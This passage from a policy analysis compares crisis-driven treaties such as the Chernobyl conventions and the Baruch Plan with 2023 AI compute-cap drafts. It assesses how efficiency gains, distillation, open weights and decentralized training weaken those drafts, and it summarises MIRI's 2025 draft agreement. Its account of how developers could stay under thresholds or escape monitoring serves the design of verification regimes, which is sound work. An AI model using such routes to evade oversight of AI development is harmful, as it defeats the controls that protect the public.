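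The convention instead requires a warning when radiation has crossed a border, or may do so, and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The Dutch delegate pointed out that the country where the accident happened would judge both how likely the radiation was to reach another country and how much it would matter. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a firmer test that would require a state to notify others once it took emergency measures to protect its own population. Some delegations objected that this went beyond the Board's mandate. Italy refused to accept the final wording on scope and reserved its position.

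GAO later found that some countries also feared the convention would allow the kind of delay that had happened at Chernobyl. A government that wanted to hide an accident could convince itself for a day or two that the radiation would probably stay within its borders.

The convention also did less for advance planning than the 1985 guidelines, which had called for neighbours to exchange data about their plants beforehand, review each other's plans and test them in exercises. Iran's delegate proposed mentioning advance emergency planning in the convention's article on bilateral agreements, and offered to delete the word "emergency" to satisfy others. He withdrew the proposal when the American delegate opposed it. Argentina complained about the loss of another article, which would have required affected countries to send their radiation measurements to the IAEA so that others could follow the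 cloud. The American delegate preferred to have one state clearly responsible for reporting, since several sources might cause confusion during a crisis.

The 1985 guidelines were about nuclear facilities and had never covered weapons, so negotiators excluded weapons from the convention by refusing to extend the prepared text, not by cutting it back. In some respects they went further than the guidelines. The convention covers any reactor "wherever located", including military ones, and the Swiss delegate described this as the first multilateral coverage of military nuclear facilities.

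The assistance convention was weakened mostly through opt-outs. A state can join but declare that it will not grant foreign helpers immunity from arrest, or that it will not accept the article on liability. France said at the final meeting that it would use several of these opt-outs. Luxembourg made the more basic complaint that a country could cause an accident, send help to a neighbour it had contaminated, and then charge the neighbour for that help.

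These compromises partly explain why the treaties passed so quickly. The United States, Belgium and Brazil noted with approval that the IAEA would need no additional money. Sweden's delegate, who would have liked the convention to cover weapons, still considered it a greater success than anyone could have expected.

### The standards and inspections that stayed voluntary

After Chernobyl, governments could also have adopted a much more demanding set of existing texts, but they declined to. By 1986 the IAEA had written 60 codes and guides on the siting, design and operation of nuclear power plants. They were voluntary, and in a 1983 survey only nine countries said they had officially endorsed them or used them as a legal requirement.

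After the accident, an expert group at the agency proposed turning some of these standards into binding minimum rules. Other members wanted compulsory international inspections, partly because IAEA experts had never inspected the Chernobyl reactor. According to GAO, many governments, including the US government, thought such a regime would infringe national sovereignty, cost too much and bring doubtful benefits. American officials also feared that countries would settle on the lowest standard acceptable to all. The agency's director general thought some binding rules might be feasible, but by 1988 nobody had made a specific proposal.

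After Chernobyl, governments supported more safety reviews by visiting IAEA teams. The teams came at a government's invitation, their reports were confidential and their advice was not binding. States agreed a Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after the accident, and it relied on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on inspections.

The accident and the agency were the same in both cases, and experts had written the technical text for both in advance. Governments quickly accepted a duty to warn each other and an orderly way to send help, but would not accept outside control over how they ran their reactors. Most of the 2023 AI proposals would require outside control of this kind.

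### A finished treaty that few states had ratified

The International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism is an even clearer example of a text that was ready before a crisis. France proposed it, and the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1999 after states had negotiated it that year. Each party must make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist attacks and be able to freeze and seize such money.

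The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force. It opened for signature in January 2000, but by 11 September 2001 only four states had ratified it: Botswana, Sri Lanka, the United Kingdom and Uzbekistan. The remaining 18 ratifications came within about six months of that day's attacks, and the convention entered into force on 10 April 2002. It now has more than 180 parties.

The UN Security Council acted even faster, passing resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks. The resolution imposed several of the convention's main duties on every UN member, including those that had not joined the convention, and called on members to ratify it. The Council could act this quickly because it already had the legal power to bind states, its five permanent members agreed, and diplomats had settled much of the wording two years earlier.

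The convention is one of the best examples of what a focusing event can do for a prepared text. But by September 2001 governments had already negotiated the whole treaty, argued over its definitions and approved the result, and the only step left was for each of them to join. No government has negotiated Miotti's treaty, so it would be at a much earlier stage when a shock came. The convention also created no new organisation. It required states to change their criminal law and supervise their banks, which they already knew how to do.

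### The Baruch Plan

A huge shock and a detailed plan can still fail to produce an agreement. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. He drew on a report that a group of US officials and scientists had finished in March. Because the plan was written after the bombings, its failure doesn't show whether drafting before a crisis helps.

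Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mining onwards, and license and inspect all others. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with a convention prohibiting the production and use of atomic weapons first and arrangements for control afterwards. Each order favoured the side that proposed it. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project while only the Americans had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

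In December 1946 the Commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote meant little without Soviet consent. According to the IAEA's *Years in Review*, the Commission failed to reach agreement over the next three years, became inactive in July 1949 and was formally dissolved in 1952. By then the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb.

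More detailed drafting would probably not have saved the plan. The two sides understood each other's proposals well enough, and neither would accept the period of weakness that the other's plan required. An AI treaty that stopped the leading developer's country before checking its rivals would raise the same problem.

President Eisenhower proposed an international nuclear agency, the IAEA, in December 1953, and it began work in 1957, more than eleven years after Baruch's speech. It didn't own the nuclear industry and couldn't punish anyone, and it did not take a new nuclear disaster to create it.

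### Chatham House's three crises

The most recent study of the question comes from Chatham House, a policy institute in London. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that the United States and China will not agree to binding rules on AI under present conditions, but that a crisis may change this. The preparations they recommend include "off-the-shelf" treaties. They mention Chernobyl and the September 2001 attacks only briefly, and draw their lessons from three other crises.

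The first is the financial crisis of 2007–08. Central banks and finance ministries rescued banks with emergency powers, and the G20, a forum of large economies, became the main place for coordination. The G20 turned the existing Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. Bank regulators then agreed Basel III, a set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the result to four conditions that held at the same time:

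- the harm was symmetric, since all the major economies suffered bank failures and frozen credit together;
- suitable institutions already existed;
- officials agreed on the facts, because they understood how trouble spread from bank to bank;
- emergency powers concentrated authority in a few bodies that could act without long negotiations.

The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked users out of their files and demanded payment. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted hospitals across the UK. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks afterwards, but little changed internationally. The study attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. Preparations can also go unused. Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness two months before the attack, but many organisations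 had not installed it.

Of the three cases, COVID-19 is the failure. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of the true toll are several times higher. Governments nevertheless followed separate national policies and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues blame disputes over the origin of the virus, mistrust of experts and a World Health Organization without enforcement powers. The International Health Regulations were already in place and required almost every country to report outbreaks and cooperate, but they did not prevent any of this.

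None of the three crises tests whether a prepared treaty helps. Existing institutions handled the response in 2008, and the study identifies no pre-crash draft of the later banking rules. WannaCry led to no treaty. After COVID-19, governments negotiated a new Pandemic Agreement, but it came late and the study describes it as weak. These cases are decent evidence that having a capable organisation in place before a crisis helps, but not that having a draft does.

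### The Kigali Amendment

The study's one example of a draft is the Kigali Amendment of 2016. It added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. HFCs are coolants that manufacturers had adopted to replace chemicals the Protocol banned. They barely harm ozone but trap a lot of heat. Wilkinson and colleagues write that an American-led amendment was fully drafted years before governments were willing to agree to it.

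Mauritius and the Federated States of Micronesia proposed an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on HFCs in 2009. The United States, Canada and Mexico submitted a joint text later that year and kept submitting versions of it until 2015. By then India, the European Union and a group of island states had offered rival texts. The final agreement gave developing countries two timetables, with India and several Gulf states in the slower group. The early drafts gave negotiators a starting point, but they still had to bargain over who would cut how much and when.

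No sudden, visible harm preceded the meeting in Kigali, so the example does not show a draft being used after a crisis. American and Chinese leaders had agreed in 2013 to work together on HFCs, industry had developed alternatives, and richer countries were prepared to pay towards the cost through the Protocol's existing fund. If anything, Kigali suggests that advocates can succeed without a disaster if they keep resubmitting a text while diplomats remove the objections one at a time, a process that took seven years in this case.

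In a comparable case, the IAEA issued recommendations in 1972 on protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage, and states adopted a convention on the subject in 1979. Watanabe names no accident that prompted the convention, and it entered into force only in February 1987, more than seven years after its adoption, whereas the notification convention took a month.

### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

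These cases make it easy to overestimate how often drafts written before a crisis are used after one, because they are all cases that somebody remembered. Wilkinson and colleagues chose theirs for variety and say they did not attempt a comprehensive audit of crises. Nobody seems to keep a list of treaty drafts that were kept ready for a crisis and never used, and such drafts leave little trace.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that advocates write 100 drafts and governments adopt three of them after a shock. A historian who starts with the three treaties will find an earlier draft behind each one and may conclude that drafting works. But a draft had only a 3 per cent chance of being adopted, and an advocate needs that figure to decide whether to spend a year on treaty language.

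Disasters that don't lead to international agreements are also easy to forget. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1987, according to Watanabe, the UN Environment Programme was still only proposing conventions on chemical accidents, modelled on the nuclear ones. One likely reason for the delay is that the gas did not cross a border, so other governments had less reason to demand a warning system.

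A second difficulty is that the drafts in the successful cases already reflected agreement among governments. Government experts wrote the IAEA guidelines at the Board's request, and the General Assembly had adopted the terrorist financing convention before 2001. Perhaps the texts made the later treaties possible, or perhaps governments were already close to agreeing and would have finished nearly as fast without them. The Chernobyl minutes lend some support to the first explanation, because the conventions reuse the guidelines' wording so closely that the drafters evidently saved time. But the drafters had only about 12 weeks between the Board's decision and the final text, and we can't know how long they would have taken without the guidelines.

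The four conditions from 2008 have a similar weakness, because three crises are too few to show which of them mattered. Chernobyl seems to have met only one or two. Most of the radioactivity stayed in the Soviet Union, and the rest fell mainly on central and northern Europe, so the harm was far from symmetric. Authority was not concentrated either, because 62 states worked by consensus and any of them could have blocked agreement. The agency already existed, which met one condition. The condition about facts may also have been met, since Soviet officials promised a full account of the accident and gave it at an IAEA conference in August, but the experts had finished drafting by the middle of that month.

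The conditions may depend on how much a treaty requires, which would reconcile the two cases. A duty to notify neighbouring countries needs fairly little agreement. New capital rules for the world's largest banks cost those banks a great deal of money, and governments may accept such costs only when they have all been hurt at once. This is a guess from two cases, but it also fits the Baruch Plan, which made enormous demands at a time when one side had all the atomic bombs.

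### Creating a new organisation after a shock

Every successful case here built on existing institutions or treaties. The Chernobyl conventions gave tasks to the IAEA, and the terrorist financing convention relied on national courts and the Security Council. The Kigali Amendment changed a treaty that was almost thirty years old. Even the Financial Stability Board, the newest body among them, replaced an earlier forum, and the G20 set it up without a treaty. The Baruch Plan, which failed, was the only proposal to call for a powerful organisation where none had existed.

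The counterexamples come from the end of the Second World War. Allied officials drafted the outline of the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks, in Washington, in the autumn of 1944, and 50 countries signed the finished Charter the following June. The Chicago Convention on aviation dates from the same months. Both treaties created new bodies, which governments founded quickly from prepared texts. But a few victorious allies could largely settle the terms among themselves, and the United States, the strongest of them, wanted the organisations to exist. An AI accident short of a catastrophe is unlikely to rearrange world politics to that extent.

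On this record, some parts of the 2023 proposals are more likely than others to be used after a crisis. A duty to report serious AI incidents, a list of contact points and a procedure for sending technical help resemble what states accepted in 1986, and an existing organisation could run them. Miotti's treaty has a few such provisions, including its hotline between leaders, and governments would be most likely to adopt these parts after a shock. The Baruch Plan is the nearest peacetime precedent for a new agency that inspects laboratories, or for an international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. A prepared draft might still shorten the negotiations over such a body, but none of these cases gives much reason to expect that a shock would make governments want one.

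## Which parts of the 2023 drafts have gone out of date?

The numerical parts are the most out of date. A threshold that looked strict in 2023 now allows much more capable models, and developers have found several ways to increase capability that aren't reflected in a count of training operations. Plans that relied on particular institutions or on American support are also out of date, though a change of policy could revive them. The duties to report dangers, consult in an emergency and revisit the rules have held up best.

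### Algorithmic efficiency

A fixed compute threshold weakens as algorithms become more efficient, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anson Ho gives this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and estimates from OpenAI's models that efficiency improved by a factor of two to five each year.

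Suppose a government had set a cap of 10^25 FLOP on training runs in 2023, and training efficiency triples every year. By 2026, each operation achieves as much as 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 operations did in 2023. A developer who stays just under the cap can then train a model that would have needed about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023.

The tripling is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table repeats the calculation for a slower and a faster rate, and applies all three rates to Miotti's cap of 10^24 FLOP.

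| Assumed gain per year | Gain over three years | 10^25 cap in 2026, in 2023 compute | 10^24 cap in 2026, in 2023 compute | Level to which the 10^24 cap would have to fall to stay equally strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 times | 11 times | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^22 |
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 1,000 times | 10^28 | 10^27 | 10^21 |

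GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twenty times the limit in Miotti's proposed treaty. If efficiency has tripled each year, a developer could now build a model of GPT-4's ability without exceeding that limit.

Estimates of the real rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a gain of two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about three times, based on the falling cost of running open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds yearly gains from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but calls its method quite unreliable. Anson Ho's best guess is also 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, about 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be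 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of ability falls, which is the rate that matters most for a cap.

The slowest rate in the table comes from Anson Ho's reading of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In the paper's experiments, most of the measured gain came from two changes: the switch to the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both help more in larger training runs. If this is right, a worldwide cap might go out of date more slowly than the other estimates suggest, because nobody could do the large runs that benefit most. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the 2.23 figure applies to runs 100,000 times larger.

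Lowering the cap to keep pace would force inspectors to watch far smaller sites. If a thousand chips can reach 10^24 FLOP in just under twelve days, 37 of them can reach the lowered cap of 3.7 × 10^22 in the same time. The computing power a dollar buys also grows about 1.3 times a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with a yearly tripling in efficiency, this cuts the cost of reaching a given ability to about a sixtieth in three years. The paper concludes that monitoring must either expand over time or be broad from the start.

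### Compute spent after the initial training

Developers increasingly improve models after the initial training, for example by rewarding them for correct answers to hard problems. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on this later stage with a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A regulator ranking the two models by training compute would have placed the older one higher. Developers publish too little about this stage for anyone to reliably estimate how fast its compute use is growing. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to new tasks, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the initial run's compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

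A model can also give better answers if it uses more compute while answering, by working through a problem in steps or by making many attempts and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could let a model trained below a compute threshold match one trained above it. Many of these techniques stop helping after a certain point, which limits the problem for now. But the paper also reproduces a test in which performance kept improving as the compute used for answering rose 10,000-fold.

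Adding this compute to the threshold would be difficult because a regulator can count training operations when a run ends, but cannot know then how much compute each future answer will use. Regulators could instead watch for unusually heavy use, but *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a powerful model needs less compute to answer as algorithms improve. A monitor set to detect today's heavy use would therefore miss equally capable use later.

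The thresholds in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* cover only development, which apparently leaves out the operations used to generate answers. Miotti foresaw part of this problem. Article I defines compute to include running a model, and Article III mentions new prompting techniques as a reason why dangerous systems will need less compute over time.

### Distillation and open weights

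In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. A developer could use a model above the compute threshold to produce one that stays below it.

Many people now have models stronger than a 2023 cap would have allowed. If every country had enforced the cap from that year, there would be few such models to copy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

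States could hardly enforce Miotti's ban on possession against models whose weights can be downloaded. A government could order a company to delete such a model, but it could not find every downloaded copy. Withdrawing API access, one of the treaty's two examples of an emergency measure, would not stop these models either, because users can run them without the developer's servers.

The gap between the leading developers and their followers is also short. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. If a ban on leading models took two years to negotiate, similar models would already be publicly available by the time it was agreed.

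### More chips in more places

The number of AI chips has grown greatly since 2023, when perhaps 30 actors could assemble enough of them for a leading model. By December 2025 the world's AI chips were equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The largest data centres held the equivalent of about 300,000 each, less than 2 per cent of the total. Global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to an analysis listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, and at that rate the stock would have roughly tripled by November 2026. Spending has also risen. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

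Developers also no longer need to put all the chips for a training run in one building. Chips that train a model together normally exchange updates constantly, so a straightforward attempt to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over ordinary home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. With a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their results, which cuts the communication about 500-fold. Adding sites makes training less efficient, and 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute for the same result.

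*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two uses for such methods. Large companies can split a run between their own data centres, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Sites of this size are still hard to hide. Volunteers and small companies can also combine their chips over the internet, and these runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading runs. In December 2025, the largest were still about 1,000 times smaller than the leading runs, and Epoch AI found them unlikely to catch up this decade.

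This is reassuring for a threshold near the frontier, but much less so for Miotti's. Templar, the largest active network in the analysis, ran at about 9 × 10^17 operations a second and would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days at that rate. INTELLECT-1, a training run conducted over the internet, used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would already have exceeded the lowered cap of 3.7 × 10^22. The treaty's declarations of large hardware concentrations could miss networks of this kind.

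The supply chain for chips has changed less than the number of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted that many of the steps in making advanced chips are each carried out by only one to three companies. By comparison, the nuclear goods that states control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Scher and colleagues still relied on this concentration in 2025. Export controls on chips, which both the MAGIC paper and the certification scheme proposed, therefore remain one of the more practical ideas from 2023, although they cannot recall chips already sold.

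### AI that speeds up AI research

The 2023 texts anticipated better algorithms, but none of the efficiency estimates above allows for AI systems that do much of the research themselves. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in the comparison period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025 according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

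METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the limits of the estimate. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the figure may not apply to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

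Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI plausibly accounts for the increase (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for acceleration, based on what it expected from future models.

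In contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind. AI had automated some parts of the process, but people were still involved. A month later, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 releases (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026).

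Both statements could be true, since AI can speed up many stages of research while slower human work still limits the overall pace. The two companies may also differ. METR's finding is stronger evidence about Anthropic than Google's is about Google, because it came from outsiders. However, one company's speed-up does not establish a rate for the industry.

METR measured ability rather than efficiency, so its result cannot be used directly in the worked example. But if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, efficiency would triple every six months instead of every year. The compute needed for a given ability would then fall to a ninth of its earlier level between two yearly reviews of Miotti's cap. Revisions every couple of months, which Heim and Koessler wanted, would become a practical necessity, but diplomats rarely work that fast.

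### Institutions and governments

Britain announced the first AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit, too late for most of the 2023 texts to use it. Plans written soon afterwards relied heavily on such institutes. Belfield wanted an International AI Agency to grow out of a network of institutes from ten countries and the EU. The institutes would test models together, agree safeguards at regular summits, monitor compliance and eventually try inspecting data centres. He treated the Biden order's reporting rules as already in place to build on.

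President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The following month Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and was told to work with companies on voluntary standards and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Both have continued to test models, and governments could use their expertise after an accident. But an agency that is supposed to resist foreign regulation is an unlikely starting point for international inspections.

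American policy also turned against binding international rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. This undermines the MAGIC paper's route to a treaty, which began with an American moratorium. If the United States also stayed out of the certification scheme, the pressure would fall on the scheme's members instead of on outsiders. Members would have to refuse goods made with American AI, and might lose access to American chips in return.

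Miotti's draft has the advantage of being vague about which authorities would receive hardware reports, so it has no defunct institute to remove. The political assumptions may hold again after an election or a serious accident, whereas the gains in training efficiency will last. An advocate revising these drafts should therefore replace the numbers first, and could save the more ambitious political clauses for later.

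### The clauses that lasted

The table sorts the main clauses and assumptions by their condition in late 2026. "Needs repair" means the idea still works but the 2023 wording does not.

| Clause or assumption | Where it appeared | Condition | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ban at 10^24 FLOP | Miotti, MAGIC | Expired | Better algorithms and later training add ability below it |
| Ban on possessing models above the limit | Miotti | Expired | People have downloaded such models |
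| National moratoria led by the United States | MAGIC | Expired for now | American policy changed |
| Trade penalties for uncertified countries | Trager and colleagues | Doubtful for now | The scheme needs the largest markets |
| Licences above set amounts of compute | Trager and colleagues | Needs repair | The licences still work, but the figures are old |
| Declaration of large chip concentrations | Miotti | Needs repair | Developers can spread a run across sites |
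| Emergency plans | Miotti | Needs repair | States can stop a training run but cannot recall open weights |
| Regular revision of thresholds | Miotti, Trager and colleagues | Needs repair | The principle holds, but annual meetings are slow |
| Export controls on chips | MAGIC, Trager and colleagues | Lasted | Few companies can make advanced chips |
| Reporting of dangers, whistleblower protection | Miotti | Lasted | Neither depends on a compute figure |
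| Hotline between leaders | Miotti | Lasted | It works for any kind of AI emergency |
| Freedom to regulate by other criteria | Miotti | Lasted | States can test what a model does |

The incident-reporting provisions are still current because an event triggers them. Under Article VIII, states and civilian developers must share evidence of dangerous development and insights about dangerous capabilities. This duty applies equally to a huge model in one data centre and a small one distilled at home. The hotline is just as durable, since leaders can use it before anyone knows how much compute was involved. Governments already accept reporting duties in other fields, such as those in the conventions adopted after Chernobyl.

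METR's work at Anthropic exposed a weakness that remains in the reporting clause. Information about a dangerous capability may help a rival build it, and Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions. Companies and governments could use the same argument to withhold most of what Article VIII asks them to share. A revised clause would need to separate the facts other states need in an emergency, such as what happened and whether it is still spreading, from details of how the developer trained the model.

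Article XI has aged fairly well because it lets states base their own rules on benchmark performance or dangerous capabilities instead of compute. This partly addresses most of the problems above, but regulators can often run such tests only once a model exists. Compute thresholds still help them decide which models to examine before then, a more modest use than marking the exact point at which AI becomes dangerous.

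The principle of adjustable thresholds has also lasted, and Scher and colleagues kept it in their 2025 draft. But Belfield described thresholds that would rise over time, so that only a small number of frontier models faced extra scrutiny, while Miotti expected them to fall, because he wanted to keep all models below a certain level of danger. Leading training runs are growing about fivefold a year and efficiency is perhaps tripling, so a regulator following Belfield would multiply the threshold by five each year, and one following Miotti would divide it by three. Unless the treaty also stated what the threshold was for, two governments could sign the same clause and disagree at the first review about whether to raise or lower it.

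## How did later drafts rewrite the compute cap?

Later drafters kept the 2023 figure of 10^24 FLOP and filled in most of what Miotti had left for negotiation: limits on chip clusters, rules for inspections, restrictions on research and a body that could change the numbers. The fullest version is the agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. They did not expect governments to adopt it soon, but wanted measures ready for when world leaders decided to act. Miotti's own campaign now asks for something simpler, a ban on superintelligence.

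### A coalition led by two countries

Article I of MIRI's draft forbids the parties to develop superintelligence or to allow work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the parties would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. Miotti had left open who would judge whether a system was too capable, but under this rule an inspector would mostly need to count the operations used in training.

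The parties form a coalition that any state may join, but the United States and China are the only initial members of its Executive Council. The Council sets policy, funds the budget and appoints the Director-General of a Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once. The technical staff track chips, classify research and test models. Council decisions require consensus, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size threshold for covered chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

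Other states can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. If the Council's members agree on an amendment, it takes effect for everyone. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules quickly and that no agreement would work without these two countries, though they expect other powerful states to bargain for seats. They suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

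### Limits on training

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Other runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance approval, and smaller runs do not.

The post-training limit deals with models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and released the weights of many. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but Scher and colleagues think they could prevent large modifications.

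A developer seeking approval must submit all the training code and data and estimate how many operations the training will need. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and agree in writing, whichever country it is in. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

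The main limit was slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. It was nominally the same as Miotti's limit but looser in practice, because training had become more efficient. If efficiency tripled in each of the two years between the drafts, the later limit was nine times looser.

### Chip clusters

Miotti asked states to declare "large concentrations" of hardware. MIRI's Article V replaces this with a threshold of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia AI chip, performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. Chips in separate places count as one cluster if they work together or if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second.

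Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and the Council could limit how many the world makes each year.

The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in about two years, and Scher and colleagues consider two years impractically slow for a secret project. They do not give a time for the post-training limit, but by the same arithmetic, someone with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could take a downloaded model past that limit in about 73 days.

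The deadlines also need to be reconciled. Article V gives states 120 days to move every covered cluster into a declared facility. An appendix sets a different schedule: authorities start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but have up to two years for the smallest. The other time limits and quotas are more consistent.

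| Requirement | Figure |
|---|---|
| Travel time to a declared facility from an international airport | 12 hours, as an example |
| First register of chip clusters | Within 120 days |
| Updates to the register | At least every 90 days |
| Notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
| Access for a challenge inspection, at a suspected secret site | Within 24 hours |
| Challenge inspections in one country | At most 20 a year |
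| Response to another party's complaint | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days |
| Review conferences | Every 3 years |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months |

### Restrictions on research

A cap on training does not stop researchers from finding ways to do more with the same compute. Miotti's treaty defines "algorithmic improvement", but none of its articles restrict it. MIRI's Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or far cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips, better ways to make them, and methods of training outside monitored facilities.

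The technical body would class each restricted topic as controlled or banned. Researchers could continue work on controlled topics under supervision. Parties could not fund, teach, host or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

Each country would name an agency to enforce these rules and set penalties. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations whose work came close to the limit.

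### Countries that stay out or leave

Miotti wrote no rules for countries outside his treaty. Under MIRI's draft, those countries normally could not buy AI chips, or the equipment to make either AI chips or other advanced chips (those made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one). They could buy the other advanced chips only with the technical body's authorisation, but could still rent monitored AI chips through cloud services. Access to hardware is therefore the main reward for joining.

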